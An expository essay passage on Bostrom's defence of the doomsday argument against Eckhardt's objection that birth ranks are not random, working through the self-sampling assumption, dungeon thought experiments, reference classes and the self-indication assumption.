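Chapter 7 of *Anthropic Bias*, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, names Eckhardt only in a footnote that lists critics. We therefore have to infer Bostrom's answer from his general remarks about randomness in the book and in a later reply to Sowers, whose objection resembles Eckhardt's. Bostrom agrees that our birth ranks were not drawn at random. He thinks the doomsday argument does not need a random draw, but that nobody is obliged to accept its conclusion.

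### The self-sampling assumption

Leslie's advice to treat one's position as typical is too vague to calculate with. The self-sampling assumption replaces it with a rule for setting credences. Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, his reply to Sowers, writes the simplest case as a formula:

Cr(I have P | the share of my reference class with P is p) = p

Here Cr stands for credence and P for any property an observer can have. If P is a particular birth rank and the reference class is all N humans who will ever live, one member in N has that rank, so your credence that it is yours should be 1/N. The doomsday calculation used this likelihood to get from 5% to 98%.

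Gott had written that your location among observers is "picked at random", and Bostrom asks who or what did the picking. The formula doesn't require a literal random pick. It only specifies how confident you should be about your own place, given what you know about everyone's. Bostrom can imagine a world where the picking is literal, because God throws darts at a map and creates a person wherever one lands, but we have no evidence of anything like that.

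The book's simplest example is a prison with 100 cells, 90 painted blue on the outside and ten painted red. Each cell holds one prisoner, who can't see the paint. A prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, however the prisoners came to be there. Bostrom supports this with a betting argument. If the prisoners all settled on 80%, each would think 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if its seller is in a blue cell. A bookmaker could buy one from every prisoner for $80 in total and collect $90. If they settled on 95%, the bookmaker could sell them similar tickets for $95 in total and pay out $90. Only a confidence of 90% protects the prisoners from a guaranteed collective loss.

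The assumption also doesn't imply that you could have been somebody else. Suppose that 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. Unless you have been tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, whether or not it makes sense to imagine yourself with different genes. A defender of the doomsday argument can therefore agree with Eckhardt that nobody alive today could have been born in the distant future.

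We know roughly when we were born, however, and much else about ourselves. Some critics conclude that we can't be random in any respect. Bostrom replies that a ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random sample after you have read the number 7 on it. If reading the number spoiled the sample, no sample could tell you anything. This is correct, but the ball was a random sample because somebody drew it at random. Eckhardt's complaint was that our birth ranks were never a random sample, so the self-sampling assumption needs some other support.

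### Ten people or a hundred

Sowers had argued that a sample is random only if every result is equally probable whenever someone takes it. Birth ranks fail this test because nobody can be born seventh until six others have been born. In one version of his experiment, an urn holds either ten or a million unmarked balls, and your boss returns when you have counted seven.

Bostrom objects that this is a poor model of birth ranks. If the urn holds ten balls, you will probably finish before the boss gets back, so a count of exactly ten is especially likely. By analogy, you would be especially likely to be the last human. He removes this oddity by stipulating that the boss is equally likely to return at any count up to the total, and the shift towards ten balls then reappears. But the boss would then have to time the return by the number of balls in the urn, like the computer that read the washing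 machine's timer. Eckhardt would deny that births work this way.

A better reply uses a dungeon with 100 numbered cells. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, one in each of cells 1 to 10. If it lands heads, it creates a hundred, one in each cell. Everyone knows the arrangement, but nobody learns their cell number until noon. In the morning, you give each result of the toss a probability of 1/2. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten cells:

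| | Tails: 10 people | Heads: 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the morning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood of being in cells 1 to 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Credence in the afternoon | 10/11 | 1/11 |

Your credence that there are only ten people rises from 50% to about 91%.

In the second version, the machine creates people one at a time. The first person wakes in cell 1, learns the number at noon and dies that night. The next day someone wakes in cell 2, and so on for ten days if the coin landed tails or a hundred if it landed heads. The cells fill in order, as births do, and on Sowers's view you should no longer reason as if you were a random sample.

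Bostrom thinks the two versions deserve the same answer. In the second, you could work out your cell from the day, or the day from your cell, but in the morning you know neither. Saying that the day is "today" helps no more than saying that your cell is "this one", so you can't infer anything from the order in which the machine works. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the order alone rules out the self-sampling assumption. In Eckhardt's token dispenser, though, you know that you are looking in the twentieth minute, so you learn nothing from token 20.

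### People not yet created

The second version also bears on Eckhardt's objection that a draw made today can't include the unborn. Suppose the coin landed heads and this is the seventh day. Ninety-three people do not exist yet, but in the morning, for all you know, you might be the person in cell 50, so you would be wrong to leave that person out of your reference class.

Bostrom argues similarly against Mark Greenberg, who wrote the *London Review of Books* essay. Greenberg said that we are necessarily alive when we consider our position in history, so the pool excludes everyone who is not alive now. Bostrom answers that you are certainly alive at whatever time it is, but you can be mistaken or ignorant about what time it is. If people at other dates are in a state you can't tell apart from your own, excluding them means giving no credence to something you might later discover.

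That works for the morning, when nobody knows the date. Eckhardt's objection concerns people who do know it, and for them the dungeon has the same problem as Leslie's emeralds. If the machine tosses its coin only on the evening of the tenth day, to decide whether to go on, someone who learns on the seventh day that they are in cell 7 would have to be 91% confident that a fair coin will land tails. So the dungeon supports including the unborn when you don't know the date, but it is much less convincing once you know that they are still to come.

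Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, describes a case based on one of Bostrom's. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would badly damage Earth but leave survivors. We firmly plan to colonise space if, and only if, it explodes. If the colonies would raise the total number of humans from 200 billion to 200 trillion, doomsday reasoning cuts the chance of an explosion from 90% to less than 1%, even if the star has already exploded and the effects have yet to reach us. Olum, a cosmologist, thinks this result is enough to reject doomsday reasoning. Bostrom denies that such cases commit anyone to believing in paranormal powers, but he finds them hard enough to accept that he looks for another theory.

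### Three conditions on ignorance

The afternoon answer of 10/11 comes from what you believed in the morning. We have never had such a morning, so a defender of the doomsday argument has to ask what we would have believed if we hadn't known our birth ranks. Chapter 6 of the book, *The Doomsday Argument*, sets out what the imagined situation would have to be like:

1. You do not know your birth rank in it.
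2. The probabilities you now think it would be rational to have in it are the ones the doomsday argument uses.
3. What you would know in it, together with your birth rank, is equivalent to what you know now, apart from irrelevant details.

These are hard to satisfy together, because there are many ways of not knowing something. To imagine not knowing whether there have ever been clouds, you could suppose that you had never been outdoors, or that you took the white things overhead for cotton candy, and your beliefs would be different in each case. Ignorance of birth rank raises a similar problem. The evidence we use to estimate the risk of extinction includes nuclear weapons and modern biology, and anyone who knows about those has a good idea of when they are living.

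In the reply to Sowers, Bostrom suggests a story that would supply the prior probabilities without revealing the date. Someone tells you that a huge bomb has been at the centre of the Earth since the beginning, and that a random mechanism set it to go off after either 100 billion or 100 trillion births. A person in an isolation chamber could reason from this, but it isn't what we know about our own future, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the two sets of information match.

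*The Doomsday Argument* also tries an approach that keeps our actual evidence. Suppose scientists find strong evidence that humanity is one of a million similar intelligent species. You then have no idea of your rank among all observers, and it seems reasonable to treat yourself as a random one. Better evidence later shows that we are alone. This puts your rank at about 60 billion, and the doomsday calculation seems to follow.

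Bostrom calls this argument "beguiling but unworkable", because you knew your rank among humans all along. Suppose that the species live one after another and that each has 200 billion members. Your rank among all observers might then be about 60 billion, 260 billion, 460 billion and so on, but you could give no credence to the ranks in between. Once the other species are excluded, only 60 billion is left, and that rank is equally probable whatever the total number of humans. Bostrom allows that someone may find a situation that meets all three conditions. Until then, a sceptic can consistently reject the probabilities that the doomsday argument needs.

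### Moments instead of people

Chapter 10 gives the sceptic a more general defence by applying the sampling rule to *observer-moments*, short stretches of an observer's life. Under the *strong self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if your present moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, suppose the only observer who ever exists is a man with severe amnesia, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any moment, he should be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room.

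This affects the dungeon because you lose some information at noon as well as gaining some. You learn that you are in cell 7, but it is no longer true that you are someone who doesn't know their cell. Bostrom says that such a loss normally makes no difference. In the dungeon it may, since everything there depends on who knows what about their own position. He thinks you may therefore put your morning and afternoon moments in different reference classes, and your answer then depends on which class you choose. Counting one morning moment and one afternoon moment for each person:

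| Reference class used in the afternoon in cell 7 | Fraction in your position if tails | Fraction in your position if heads | Credence in tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moments in the dungeon | 1/20 | 1/200 | 10/11 |
| Afternoon moments in cells 1 to 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| The afternoon moment in cell 7 only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

He regards both 10/11 and 1/2 as rational answers. Answering 1/2 does not violate Bayes' theorem, because the morning credences depended on being in the dark.

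The same choice arises with human history. People in the distant future may have very different beliefs and interests from ours, and perhaps minds that run on different hardware. Those born after the first 200 billion will also know that the smaller total was wrong, whereas we don't yet know whether it is. Your birth rank changes your estimate of humanity's prospects only if you include these later people in your reference class. Bostrom adds that the argument is more persuasive against a future containing vast numbers of people very much like us, because we have less reason to exclude them.

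Bostrom allows the result Eckhardt wanted, but for a different reason. Eckhardt excludes future people because they do not exist yet. Bostrom bases the decision on how much their situation differs from ours, and reasonable people may disagree about that. The same person may also use different reference classes at different times.

Not every reference class is acceptable. The simplest one, which includes only moments that you can't tell apart from your own, would make much of cosmology impossible. The universe may be so large that random processes somewhere produce brains having every possible experience. Some observers would then measure the temperature of the background radiation left over from the early universe as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, whether the true figure was 2.7 or 3.1. If your reference class contained only observers who had seen exactly what you have seen, your measurement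 would be no evidence for either figure. It can be evidence only if the class also includes observers who get other results.

The case against the widest reference class is weaker. Bostrom rejects that class mainly because of results like the one about the exploding star, which he says Leslie was willing to accept. Someone who agrees with Leslie lacks this reason to narrow the class. But Bostrom does identify a real difference between the doomsday argument and ordinary science. The inference about background radiation works with almost any reasonable reference class, whereas the doomsday argument works only if the class includes people who may be very unlike us.

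### The self-indication assumption

The shift can also disappear when the reference class is wide. Bostrom supposes that we know of a million civilisations that will have 200 billion members each and a million that will have 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of them, but we don't know which kind. With a prior of 5% for the smaller size, the odds that humanity is small are 1 to 19. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to belong to a given large civilisation as to a given small one, so finding that you are human changes the odds to 1 to 19,000. Finding that you are among the first 200 billion in your species changes them back to 1 to 19. If we only suspect that there are other civilisations, and don't know what proportion of them are small, the doomsday argument still works.

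The *self-indication assumption* extends this correction to people who might have existed. It says that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. In the dungeon, it makes you 10/11 confident of heads in the morning, and learning that you are in the first ten cells brings you back to exactly 1/2. In general, it supplies the factor N that cancels the likelihood 1/N. Bostrom objects that nothing cancels the N when you don't know your rank. He imagines physicists about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Olum accepts this conclusion if the theories are equally likely before anyone counts observers. But he suggests that a theory may deserve a lower prior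 in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would give the physicists a reason to run the test. He would have to leave that discount out of estimates of humanity's future, because there it would bring back the doomsday shift.

Monton and Bradley later disagreed about whether the doomsday argument requires knowing one's birth rank. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that it does not, and takes this as support for the self-indication assumption. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's version fails.

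Olum also returns to the question of how people are selected, using two experiments. In both, a coin toss decides whether the experimenter puts ten people or a thousand into numbered rooms, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. In the first experiment, she picks everyone at random from a very large pool. You were a hundred times as likely to be picked if she needed a thousand people, which offsets the evidence from your low room number, so the odds are even. In the second, she had decided to include you regardless, and you should be 99% confident there are only ten people. Olum says the doomsday argument treats us like the guaranteed participant. But if there are a thousand people in the rooms, most of them can't have had that guarantee, and he sees no reason to think we are special.

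Bostrom would not accept the random pool as a model of existence either. He imagines a messenger who picks a possible person at random, checks whether that person exists, and reports the result to an angel. If the person exists, the angel gains evidence of a large population, because the answer could have been no. When you ask whether you yourself exist, the answer can't be no. This distinguishes us from the angel, but also from Olum's guaranteed participant, who was certain of a place before the coin landed.
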